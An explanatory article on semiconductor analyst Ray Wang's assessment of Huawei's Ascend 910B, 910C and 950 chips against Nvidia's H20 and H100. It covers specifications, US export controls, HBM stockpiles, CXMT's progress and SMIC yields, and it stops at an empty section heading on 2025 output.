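# Ray Wang on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and how they compare with Nvidia's

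## Who is Ray Wang, and which chips does he compare?

Ray Wang is a semiconductor analyst who writes about memory chips, US export controls and the hardware behind Chinese artificial intelligence. He compares the Ascend chips made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, with those of Nvidia, the American firm that leads the world market for AI chips. The US government has restricted Nvidia's sales to China since October 2022. How much those restrictions hurt Chinese AI developers depends on how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can make.

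Wang's fullest comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's chips takes up only a few paragraphs of *Mapping China's HBM Advances*, an April 2025 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk that is otherwise about Chinese memory makers. He put Huawei's Ascend 910B well behind the Nvidia H20, the best foreign chip then on sale in China. He called the newer Ascend 910C competitive, but thought Chinese firms still preferred Nvidia for its software and its reliability in large installations.

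### Career and publications

At the time of that article, Wang was an independent analyst in Washington, after periods in Taipei and Seoul, and wrote his own newsletter, SemiPractice. Two months later, on 17 June, Futurum (2025), a technology research and advisory company, announced that he would be its research director for semiconductors. According to the announcement, he holds a master's degree in foreign service from Georgetown University, had worked at the consultancy DGA–Albright Stonebridge and at two Washington think tanks, and had advised technology firms and institutional investors. His background is in policy and business rather than chip design, and his writing is strongest on supply chains.

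Wang's latest article on Futurum's author page is dated 13 November 2025. By February 2026 he was writing for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip supply chain. He is not R "Ray" Wang, the founder of Constellation Research.

His work that bears on Huawei, in order of date:

- December 2024: Wang, in *Export Controls and HBM*, a guest piece for ChinaTalk, on new US limits on memory sales to China.
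- April 2025: the ChinaTalk article with the comparison of Huawei and Nvidia.
- June 2025: a study of high-bandwidth memory, written with Nomad Semi.
- Short posts on X, under the name @rwang07.
- February 2026: "Memory Mania", a SemiAnalysis article on the worldwide memory shortage, written with Dylan Patel, who runs the firm, and three others.
- June 2026: Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, on China's leading maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

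SemiAnalysis also published two widely read studies of Huawei's chips in 2025. Both came out before Wang joined the firm, and neither lists him as an author, so their findings are not his.

### How he gets his numbers

Wang relies heavily on supply-chain checks, in which he asks companies late in the production process how much work they are doing on a given chip. Every AI chip goes through advanced packaging, where a factory mounts the processor and its memory on a common base, and then through testing. The volumes at those two stages therefore give a fair idea of how many chips will ship. In early March 2025, Wang used these checks to calculate that Nvidia was on pace to ship about 1.4 million H20s that year.

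These checks become outdated quickly. Data from mid-January pointed to a steep fall in H20 orders, but by the start of February Wang was seeing the opposite. He reported both results and added that Chinese buyers might have been rushing to order ahead of a ban, in which case the orders reflected fear of the ban as well as need. A more basic limit is that a packaging company knows how many chips pass through its plant but not how fast they run in a customer's data centre, so the checks provide evidence about supply but little about performance. And since Wang does not name the companies he talks to, nobody else can repeat the checks.

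He gets the rest of his information from brokers' research and private conversations. His December 2024 article uses Goldman Sachs for market shares and Morgan Stanley for demand. In April 2025 he cited Hyundai Motor Securities, a Seoul broker, for the plans of the memory maker CXMT. Between those two articles, he cut his estimate of how far CXMT trailed the leaders from between six and eight years to three or four. The three-year estimate depended on that one broker's note, and he qualified it with "if true."

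He acknowledges the weakness. Public data are scarce, the Chinese chip industry is opaque and changes fast, and memory analysts in South Korea told him they had the same trouble. He also conceded that he had left out several steps in making high-bandwidth memory, including bonding, and guessed that these would be easier for Chinese firms than the steps he covered. That guess now looks doubtful, because in June 2026 Wang and colleagues named the stacking of memory dies as the main obstacle for CXMT.

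By then he had better evidence. CXMT was preparing to go public, and the SemiAnalysis team could check its own model against the revenue, margins and product mix in CXMT's filings. Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange and has filed no such prospectus, so anyone who estimates its chip output still relies largely on the kind of evidence Wang used in 2025.

### What an AI chip has to do

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To run the model, a computer multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results. An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of these multiplications at once. Engineers measure its computing power in TFLOPS, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second.

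But the chip has to fetch the weights from memory before it can multiply anything. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can fetch each second, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* that with slow memory the processor often sits idle until the data arrive, and that no company spending billions on a data centre can accept chips that do nothing 90 percent of the time.

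A made-up example shows how lopsided this can get. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, on a chip with 300 TFLOPS of computing power and 2 TB/s of bandwidth. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the weights:

- reading: 70 gigabytes ÷ 2,000 gigabytes per second = 35 milliseconds
- arithmetic: 70 billion weights × 2 operations ÷ 300 trillion per second = about 0.5 milliseconds

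With a single user, the processor is idle nearly 99 percent of the time, so doubling its TFLOPS would gain almost nothing. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. In this example, computing takes as long as reading the weights at about 75 users. Beyond that number, computing power limits the chip.

Each user also needs separate memory. While a model writes, the chip stores a record of the conversation so far, called the KV cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Advanced Packaging and HBM Capacity Remain Key Bottleneck for Global Compute*, from Wang's former research group at Futurum, explains this and argues that memory is the tighter constraint in inference (running a finished model). Training (building a model from data) processes many tokens at once and so makes fuller use of the processor,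 though Futurum says bandwidth often limits training too. Wang sometimes writes of "inference training", which is not a standard term. He seems to mean the whole workload of reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and so rely heavily on memory.

Large models need many chips at once, and the chips must constantly exchange results. The speed of the links between them is the third quantity that matters, and slow links are one reason a chip that performs well on its own can do worse than expected in a cluster.

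Chipmakers use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, to address the fetching problem. Manufacturers stack several DRAM dies (single pieces of processed silicon) and place the stack right beside the processor. Each generation (HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3 and HBM3E) is faster than the last. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In his December 2024 article, Wang put HBM at half the total cost of an Nvidia H100, with packaging and the processor together at 40 percent. Patel has made a similar estimate for Nvidia's chips generally. If memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip, as these estimates suggest, a memory analyst like Wang is a reasonable person to ask about Huawei's chips.

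### The chips in the comparison

The Nvidia H100 is the baseline for the other chips here. It began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI, and US rules kept it out of China. The H20 is the version Nvidia made for China to comply with those rules. It has a fraction of the H100's computing power but more memory and bandwidth, an odd combination that suited inference very well. Wang dates the first H20 shipments to the second quarter of 2024 and estimates that China had received more than a million by April 2025.

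Huawei's Ascend 910B dates from 2023. It has four stacks of HBM2E, and Wang rated it about level with Nvidia's A100, the predecessor to the H100. The Ascend 910C combines two 910B-class dies in one package and has eight memory stacks. Wang assessed the 910C in April 2025, when the chip had little public record. He still called it "upcoming" and said its adoption in China's AI industry was unclear. That same month, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek and others were using it for inference.

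Huawei also sells the 910C in CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the chips by optical network so that they work as one system. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* compares this system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 much newer chips, and attributes Huawei's advantage to the system and its networking, not the individual chip. Wang's April article compares chips and does not discuss CloudMatrix.

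Both companies have since released newer chips. Huawei's most powerful is now the Ascend 950. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that it has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100.

### What the US has let China buy

US policy limits both the finished chips that Nvidia may sell to China and the parts and machinery that Huawei's suppliers need to make chips. The rules of October 2022 and October 2023 covered the A100, the H100 and much chipmaking equipment, but they still allowed Chinese firms to buy HBM in bulk.

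On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department closed that gap by limiting memory bandwidth to 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack area. CSIS explains that the rule bans HBM2E and everything after it, but allows the older HBM2 on conditions that forbid its use in AI chips. The 910B and 910C use HBM2E, and CSIS names those two product lines as key targets. The ban applies to Samsung and SK Hynix because they make their memory with American equipment. Huawei had bought most of its HBM from Samsung before the rule took effect, and according to Wang it also got some afterwards.

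In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government would require a licence to sell the H20 to China, or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Wang treated this as a ban because he thought Nvidia was unlikely to get a licence, but he was proved wrong within three months. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* recounts that the Trump administration reversed course in July 2025, and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the US had to let Nvidia resume sales to get Chinese shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets moving again.

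The administration went further in December 2025 and approved the H200, which pairs the H100's processor design with larger and faster memory. The chips had to travel through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior commerce official, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived.

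The first H200s for the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, and by then each delivery also needed a Chinese import licence. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company's American allowance was thought to be 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the Chinese mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, as it announced on 17 November (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

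Two days later a new US rule took effect, aimed at Chinese firms that rent Nvidia chips abroad instead of buying them. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing limits (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the government's own unit, and it is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The rule also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

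Not all of China's Nvidia chips came through legal sales. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article of 4 December, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. They grant that some of the gap is ordinary servers, which are not restricted, and that China counts by where a product was made while Taiwan counts by where it was shipped. They infer from prices that AI chips are among the shipments, since the servers that reach China through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

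## How do the Ascend 910B and 910C perform beside Nvidia's H20 and H100?

In April 2025, Wang wrote that the Ascend 910B delivers only about 40 percent of the H20's performance in a cluster, and that the H20 has about 6.7 times less computing power than the H100. He also rated the 910B on par with the A100 and called the 910C competitive in both computing and memory.

Most of these claims are easy to check against published specifications. The 40 percent figure is harder to check, because on paper the 910B has two and a half times the H20's computing power. Wang does not name a source for the figure or say which model the chips ran, how many chips the cluster had, or whether anyone measured the result.

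### The four chips on paper

The Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists specifications for the H100 and both Huawei chips. The H20 figures come from a seller's listing that Tom's Hardware found before the chip went on sale. Computing power here means the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training.

| Chip | Computing power (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
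|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | 3.2 |

The 910B memory size given here differs from the 32 GB given by Blablová and Rahman. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found from Huawei's technical documents that the 910B is a family of at least four models, with computing power between 280 and 400 TFLOPS. Three of them have 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. Only the weakest, the 910B4, has 32 GB, and its bandwidth is 0.8 TB/s.

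Wang's comparison with the A100 is reasonable, since that chip has 312 TFLOPS and about 1.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth. But a Huawei executive put the 910B at 80 percent of the A100's efficiency in training language models, though ahead in some other tests, according to TechRadar's *Huawei claims its AI chip is faster than Nvidia A100*. CSET found that about 20 of the top model's 400 TFLOPS came from a change in what Huawei counts as an operation.

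Wang's comparison of the H20 with the H100 is also correct. The H100's 989 teraflops are 6.7 times the H20's 148, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the same ratio from Nvidia's specifications. The H20 has about a fifth more memory and bandwidth than the H100. Wang also says Chinese buyers preferred the H20 to the H100 for inference, but this is difficult to establish from sales when only the H20 was legally available.

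Wang calls the 910C "competitive" but does not say with which chip. The 910C has five times the computing power of the H20, a third more memory and four fifths of the bandwidth. Compared with the H100, it has about three quarters of the computing power and almost the same bandwidth. Both comparisons support him on paper, but he had little information about the chip. CSET had found Huawei documents that cut the 910C's core count from 50 to 24, the same as a 910B, and Tom's Hardware at first thought the chip had only one computing die.

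### Why the 910B can lose to a chip with less computing power

Memory bandwidth can account for Wang's 40 percent. The following calculation is not his, and he may have reached the figure another way.

Take a model with 24 billion weights of two bytes each. That makes 48 GB, which fits on any of the four chips. With a single user, reading the weights for each token takes:

- Ascend 910B: 48 GB ÷ 1.6 TB/s = 30 milliseconds
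- Ascend 910C: 48 GB ÷ 3.2 TB/s = 15 milliseconds
- H100: 48 GB ÷ 3.3 TB/s = about 14.5 milliseconds
- H20: 48 GB ÷ 4.0 TB/s = 12 milliseconds

The 910B therefore generates text at 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40 of the H20's speed, and the 910C at 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80. These ratios don't depend on the model's size, because speed is proportional to memory bandwidth as long as bandwidth is the limit. The 910B's bandwidth is likewise 1.6 ÷ 4.0 = 0.40 of the H20's.

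Suppose the user gives the model a 10,000-token document to read before it answers. Engineers call this reading stage prefill, and the writing stage decode. In prefill the chip works on many tokens at once, so it rarely has to wait for the weights, and arithmetic takes up most of the time. The document needs about 24 billion × 2 × 10,000 = 480 trillion operations. At full speed the H20 would take 3.2 seconds, the 910B 1.3 seconds, the 910C 0.6 and the H100 0.5. The H20 is therefore the slowest of the four at prefill, though it is the fastest at decode. Training is also heavy on arithmetic, so on specifications both Huawei chips should beat the H20 there too.

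Which chip is faster during decode also depends on how many people it serves at once. Because the H20 has so little computing power, its processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users in this example, while the 910B reaches that point at about 235. The two chips would produce text at the same rate at around 93 users, and the 910B would be faster beyond that.

In practice, the H20 would keep its lead for longer than that. Each user adds a KV cache, which the chip must read along with the weights. The 910B also runs out of memory. After loading the model, it has 16 GB left for these caches, or about 170 MB for each of 93 users, while the H20 has 48 GB left.

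So 40 percent is a reasonable figure for the 910B when it generates answers for a modest number of users, but not for prefill or training. Its exact match with the memory bandwidth ratio suggests that it came from specifications or from a test in which memory bandwidth limited speed. But Wang wrote "in a cluster configuration", so the figure may instead reflect the speed of the links between chips. Blablová and Rahman list link bandwidth as 392 gigabytes per second for the 910B and 900 for the H100. If the H20 has the same links as the H100, the ratio is 0.44, which is also close to Wang's figure.

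### What the 910C has achieved in tests

Specifications only set an upper limit on speed. In the best-known test result for the 910C, DeepSeek researchers reportedly found that it reached 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*, this was better than expected, and hand-tuned code could improve performance further.

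TrendForce's *DeepSeek Reportedly Reveals Huawei’s Ascend 910C Reaches 60% of NVIDIA H100’s Inference* traces the finding to a Chinese outlet, AGI Hunt, through two Western technology sites. The article does not specify the model, the number of users or the number of chips. Those details can reverse a ranking, as the example above shows.

Even so, 60 percent is low for the 910C. The chip has 97 percent of the H100's bandwidth and 76 percent of its computing power, so it should do better than 60 percent whichever of the two limits its performance. The most likely cause of the shortfall is Huawei's less mature software. Epoch AI also expects real gaps between Huawei and Nvidia to be wider than the specifications imply, because Nvidia's software makes fuller use of the hardware.

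Blablová and Rahman read the result more favourably, concluding that the 910C reached about 80 percent of its own maximum. They base this on 60 percent of the H100's theoretical 989 TFLOPS, which is 593. But the same note cites SemiAnalysis benchmarks in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 TFLOPS. Sixty percent of that is 420 to 450, which is less than 60 percent of the 910C's maximum. If memory was the bottleneck in DeepSeek's test, neither calculation is a reliable estimate of the 910C's computing throughput.

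In December 2025 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a harsher assessment, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues that Huawei is falling further behind and that the US should keep its export controls. McGuire cites the DeepSeek result as evidence that Nvidia's H200 is much better for training, but the reports describe an inference test. He also describes the result inconsistently, saying in one place that the 910C performs "60 percent as well" as the H100 and in another that the H100 is "60 percent better", which would put the 910C at 63 percent. In an appendix he makes the comparison with the H200 instead. These problems don't show that the 910C performs better, but McGuire's 60 percent repeats the same second-hand number, so it is not further evidence for it.

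The DeepSeek figure also allows a rough comparison of the 910C with the H20, which mattered most to Chinese buyers in April 2025. Before the H20 entered mass production, SemiAnalysis wrote that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running language models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted the US to block H20 sales, gives the same 20 percent for the H20 by name. The H20's bandwidth is also 20 percent higher than the H100's. If the H20 runs at 1.2 times the H100's speed and the 910C at 0.6 times, the 910C runs at 0.5 times the H20's speed, well below the 0.80 times expected from bandwidth alone.

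This estimate combines different tests and could easily be off, but it suggests that Wang's description "competitive" was generous for inference. The 910B may have the same weakness. If Wang's 40 percent figure came from specifications, the chip's real performance was probably lower.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them, as in CloudMatrix 384. Wang does not appear to have commented on that system. SemiAnalysis published the best-known analysis of it, by Dylan Patel, Daniel Nishball, Myron Xie and five others, in the same month as Wang's article.

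The system fills 16 cabinets. Twelve hold 32 Ascend 910Cs each, 384 in total, and the other four hold the switches that connect them. Any chip can exchange data with any other over the same fast network. The network needs 6,912 optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light and back, or 18 per chip. SemiAnalysis describes the links as entirely optical, whereas Epoch AI says they are copper inside each cabinet and optical fibre between cabinets.

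Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* sets out SemiAnalysis' figures. It credits the 910C with 780 TFLOPS, slightly more than Blablová and Rahman do, and each Nvidia chip in the GB200 NVL72 with 2,500:

- CloudMatrix 384: 384 chips × 780 TFLOPS = about 300 PFLOPS (thousands of TFLOPS)
- GB200 NVL72: 72 chips × 2,500 TFLOPS = 180 PFLOPS

Each Huawei chip has less than a third of the computing power of its Nvidia rival, but Huawei's system uses more than five times as many chips, giving it 1.7 times the total computing power. The system also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the total bandwidth.

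But CloudMatrix draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's cabinet. That is 3.9 times as much in total and 2.3 times as much per unit of computing power. (The ratios in SemiAnalysis' article are slightly higher, at 4.1 and 2.5.) Nvidia designed a comparable optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable.

SemiAnalysis argues that the extra power matters little in China, which has plenty of electricity and few advanced chips. Tom's Hardware quotes a price of $56 per megawatt-hour for some Chinese regions. At that price, the electricity to run a CloudMatrix around the clock would cost about $275,000 a year, which is not much for a machine with 384 AI chips.

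The benefit of the larger network depends on the job. According to Epoch AI, the links carry 0.4 TB/s per chip in CloudMatrix and 0.9 TB/s in Nvidia's cabinet, so Nvidia's are more than twice as fast for any job that fits on 72 chips. Beyond the cabinet, Nvidia's links drop to 0.1 TB/s, while a CloudMatrix job can spread over all 384 chips at the full 0.4 TB/s. This suits mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's, which consist of many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Operators can spread these sub-networks over many chips, but the chips then have to exchange data constantly.

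Huawei published results for this kind of model in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team ran DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, with one sub-network on each die. During decode, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second, with every user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. When the team cut the permitted wait to 15 milliseconds, each chip had to serve fewer users at once and its output fell to 538 tokens per second.

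The team, from Huawei and the Chinese AI infrastructure company SiliconFlow, reports more tokens per TFLOPS than published results for the H100 and for the H800, an earlier version of the H100 for China. This measure favors the 910C, which has nearly the H100's bandwidth but only about three quarters of its computing power in the 8-bit arithmetic used in the test. When bandwidth limits speed, dividing by TFLOPS gives the 910C an advantage of almost 30 percent even without better software. The results do show that a well-tuned CloudMatrix can run a very large model efficiently, which no one would have expected from the 60 percent figure.

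Chinese companies could not legally buy the GB200 NVL72, so their relevant alternative to CloudMatrix in early 2025 was a cluster of H20s. On paper, 384 H20s would have 57 PFLOPS, less than a fifth of CloudMatrix's computing power, but more total memory bandwidth, at 1,536 TB/s compared with 1,229 TB/s. CloudMatrix is better for training and prefill, but the H20s are still better for decode if the network does not slow them down.

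### The Ascend 950

Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, has less computing power than the 910C. Epoch AI puts the 950 at about 1,000 TFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, while the results from Zuo and colleagues imply about 1,500 for the 910C. Huawei shrank each of the two computing dies from roughly 665 to 400 square millimetres, and Epoch AI thinks the reason is that smaller dies are easier to make without defects. The 950 can also do 4-bit arithmetic at about 2,000 TFLOPS. According to McGuire, Huawei's 2025 chips had no built-in support for the 4-bit format, so the 950 could still be faster for models that tolerate such low precision.

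The Ascend 950 comes in two versions that differ mainly in memory. The 950PR has 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the same as the old 910B, and Huawei intends it for prefill, where bandwidth matters less. The 950DT has 4 TB/s, which equals the H20 and exceeds the H100. Huawei now has a chip that should match the H20 for decode on paper, about two and a half years after Nvidia began shipping the H20.

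Nvidia's chips have also improved. Its B300 has nearly seven times the 950's computing power in 4-bit arithmetic and twice the 950DT's bandwidth. Epoch AI expects the gap in computing power to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

Customers have only just begun to use the 950 at scale. Huawei planned to open its cloud service on Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September 2026 and elsewhere on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first cluster of 950DTs began operating in mid-November and serves overseas customers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts its cost at $150 million.

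Huawei also plans a much larger successor to CloudMatrix, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 chips. Epoch AI warns against comparing its size directly with the 72 chips in Nvidia's system. At that scale Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so distant chips have to share parts of the network. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows them down.

McGuire calculated from Huawei's 2025 roadmap that the company would have no chip better than Nvidia's H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived at the end of 2027. Huawei has since moved the launch forward. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third.

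## How many Ascend chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made roughly 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Memory is now the main limit on production. Each Ascend chip needs working processor dies and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Wang argued in December 2024 that export controls would leave China short of both. He expected China's chip industry not to feel the effects until late 2025 or 2026, because many firms had bought extra equipment in advance.

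### The memory stockpile

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, twice as many as a 910B. SemiAnalysis later quantified the purchases from Samsung that Wang had described. Samsung shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

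Wang had mentioned reports that Huawei and Baidu were hoarding Samsung memory, and two figures in his December 2024 article fit those reports. China accounted for 20 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue that year, but Chinese AI chips used only about 1 percent of the world's HBM. Even if Samsung had just a quarter of the world market, Chinese firms were buying about five times as much HBM as they were using.

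SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. Epoch AI has since calculated that some was left. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks and that one chip in five failed in packaging:

- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.80 = 10.4 million stacks
- used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 4 + 610,000 910Cs × 8) ÷ 0.80 = 7.6 million stacks
- left for 2026: 2.8 million stacks, or 2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 280,000 910Cs

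Smuggling adds to this. In one method SemiAnalysis described, intermediaries shipped non-working chips with HBM attached. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3. According to their industry contacts, firms in third countries ship partly assembled modules that the rules do not treat as finished AI chips, and Chinese companies then remove the memory and mount it on their own processors. The amount smuggled is not publicly known. Epoch AI estimates that it is enough for about 230,000 chips over 2025 and 2026, but calls this estimate highly speculative.

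### How far behind is CXMT?

Once the foreign memory runs out, Huawei will depend mainly on CXMT. In December 2024, Wang estimated that CXMT was six to eight years behind the leaders. It had just begun mass-producing HBM2, which Samsung had made since 2016 and SK Hynix since 2018. In April 2025, he cut his estimate to about four years, based on reports that CXMT planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. The lag would be three years if CXMT produced HBM3E in 2027, because the leaders had sold it since 2024.

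In December Wang compared products that CXMT and its rivals had already made, but in April he compared the rivals' past launches with CXMT's plans. Much of the apparent catching up between the two estimates would therefore happen only if CXMT kept to its schedule.

Wang had technical reasons to think CXMT could make HBM. It could already make DRAM with circuits fine enough for HBM3. The consultancy TechInsights found that CXMT's newest memory was about as dense as the leading manufacturers' memory in 2021, though on a larger die and with an unknown yield. HBM3E needs finer circuits. CXMT cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits, but Micron made DRAM of the necessary class without them in 2021. Wang expected HBM3 from CXMT in the first half of 2026 and said it was too early to judge HBM3E. He also warned that CXMT's stock of foreign equipment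 would last only until 2026 or 2027, and that the American engineers who serviced its machines had orders to leave.

Zakaria's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (2025) followed up Wang's article for ChinaTalk late that year. Zakaria found that CXMT was still at HBM2 and cited experts who doubted that its HBM3 yield would pass 40 percent before the second half of 2026. In the longer run, he expected CXMT to reach a second-rate HBM4 and then struggle with HBM4E, which needs EUV machines and an advanced processor-type die at the base of each stack.

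Wang's HBM3 forecast turned out too optimistic. In June 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply of eight-layer HBM3. In their model, they assume that 35 percent of the DRAM dies work and 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. They expect a lower yield with twelve layers but give no figure. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70 percent survival rate for eight layers means about 96 percent for each layer. Then 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent.

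CXMT also had little financial reason to hurry into HBM once a worldwide shortage drove up the price of ordinary DRAM. In April 2025, before the shortage, Wang thought it made strong business sense for the company to concentrate on HBM3 and HBM3E. By the first quarter of 2026, CXMT's operating margin had reached about 70 percent. A wafer of ordinary DRAM provides more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. At the end of 2025 CXMT devoted only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month to HBM. Wang and colleagues expect that number to rise to nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, partly because they assume that the Chinese government will press the company to make more.

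They also saw a growing chance that CXMT would skip HBM3 and go straight to HBM3E. CXMT has now begun making HBM3E in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, so mass production in 2027 is still possible. But no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

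Huawei already ships HBM under its own name without saying who makes it. It also plans to disclose an HBM design with twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). More pins can carry more data at once, so the plan fits a prediction by Wang and colleagues that Huawei and CXMT would use custom memory to close their bandwidth gap. The denser design would not help with stacks that fail in assembly.

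### How many of SMIC's dies work?

Wang has said much less about processors than about memory. In December 2024 he wrote that SMIC was struggling to make chips below 7 nanometres (nm) at commercially viable yields. Taken literally, that excludes the Ascend 910B and 910C, which SMIC makes on a 7 nm-class process. In April 2025 he mentioned SMIC's yield problems again, but only as a warning of what CXMT might face. He does not appear to have published a yield figure for any Ascend chip.

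Several other estimates exist:

- In November 2024, Reuters' sources put the 910C at about 20 percent and the 910B at 50 percent, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024).
- In February 2025 the Financial Times reported nearly 40 percent for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20 percent a year earlier. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) adds that this made the production line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.
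- In May 2025 the brokerage Mizuho estimated about 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).
- Morgan Stanley also expected 30 percent in 2025, rising to 70 percent by 2027, as reported by Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

The Reuters figure for the 910C may describe finished chips, and the others single dies. Each 910C joins two dies. If half of the dies work and the factory joins them without testing them first, both will work only 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the time, which could explain a drop in yield from 50 to 20 percent. Testing the dies before joining them should prevent such a drop.

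Yield also depends heavily on the size of the die. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, and a large die is more likely to catch one. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−A × D), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Suppose SMIC gets 40 percent on the 910C's 665 mm² dies and then uses the same process for the 400 mm² dies of the Ascend 950:

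- defect density: D = −ln(0.40) ÷ 6.65 = 0.138 per cm²
- yield of the smaller die: e^(−0.138 × 4.00) = 0.58, or 58 percent

If the larger die yields only 30 percent, the smaller one yields 48 percent.

Morgan Stanley counts 78 of the 910B dies on a wafer. At a 40 percent yield, 31 of them work, enough for 15 of the 910C chips. The same wafer has room for about 130 of the smaller dies, of which 75 would work, enough for 37 Ascend 950s. Huawei gets more than twice as many chips from each wafer, though each chip contains less silicon. The model is crude, partly because chipmakers can switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest, but it supports Epoch AI's explanation for the smaller dies. Epoch AI adds that Huawei had a greater need for good yields in 2026 because the 950 relies mostly on SMIC, whereas many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's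 chips.

Packaging causes further losses. In December 2024 Wang called it one of China's weaknesses, because TSMC had about 90 percent of the world's capacity for the method that joins HBM to a processor. He could not tell how well Chinese packagers such as JCET and Tongfu would do this work. By June 2026 he and his colleagues considered packaging more manageable than CXMT's other problems, because export controls restrict it less.

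### Output in 2025

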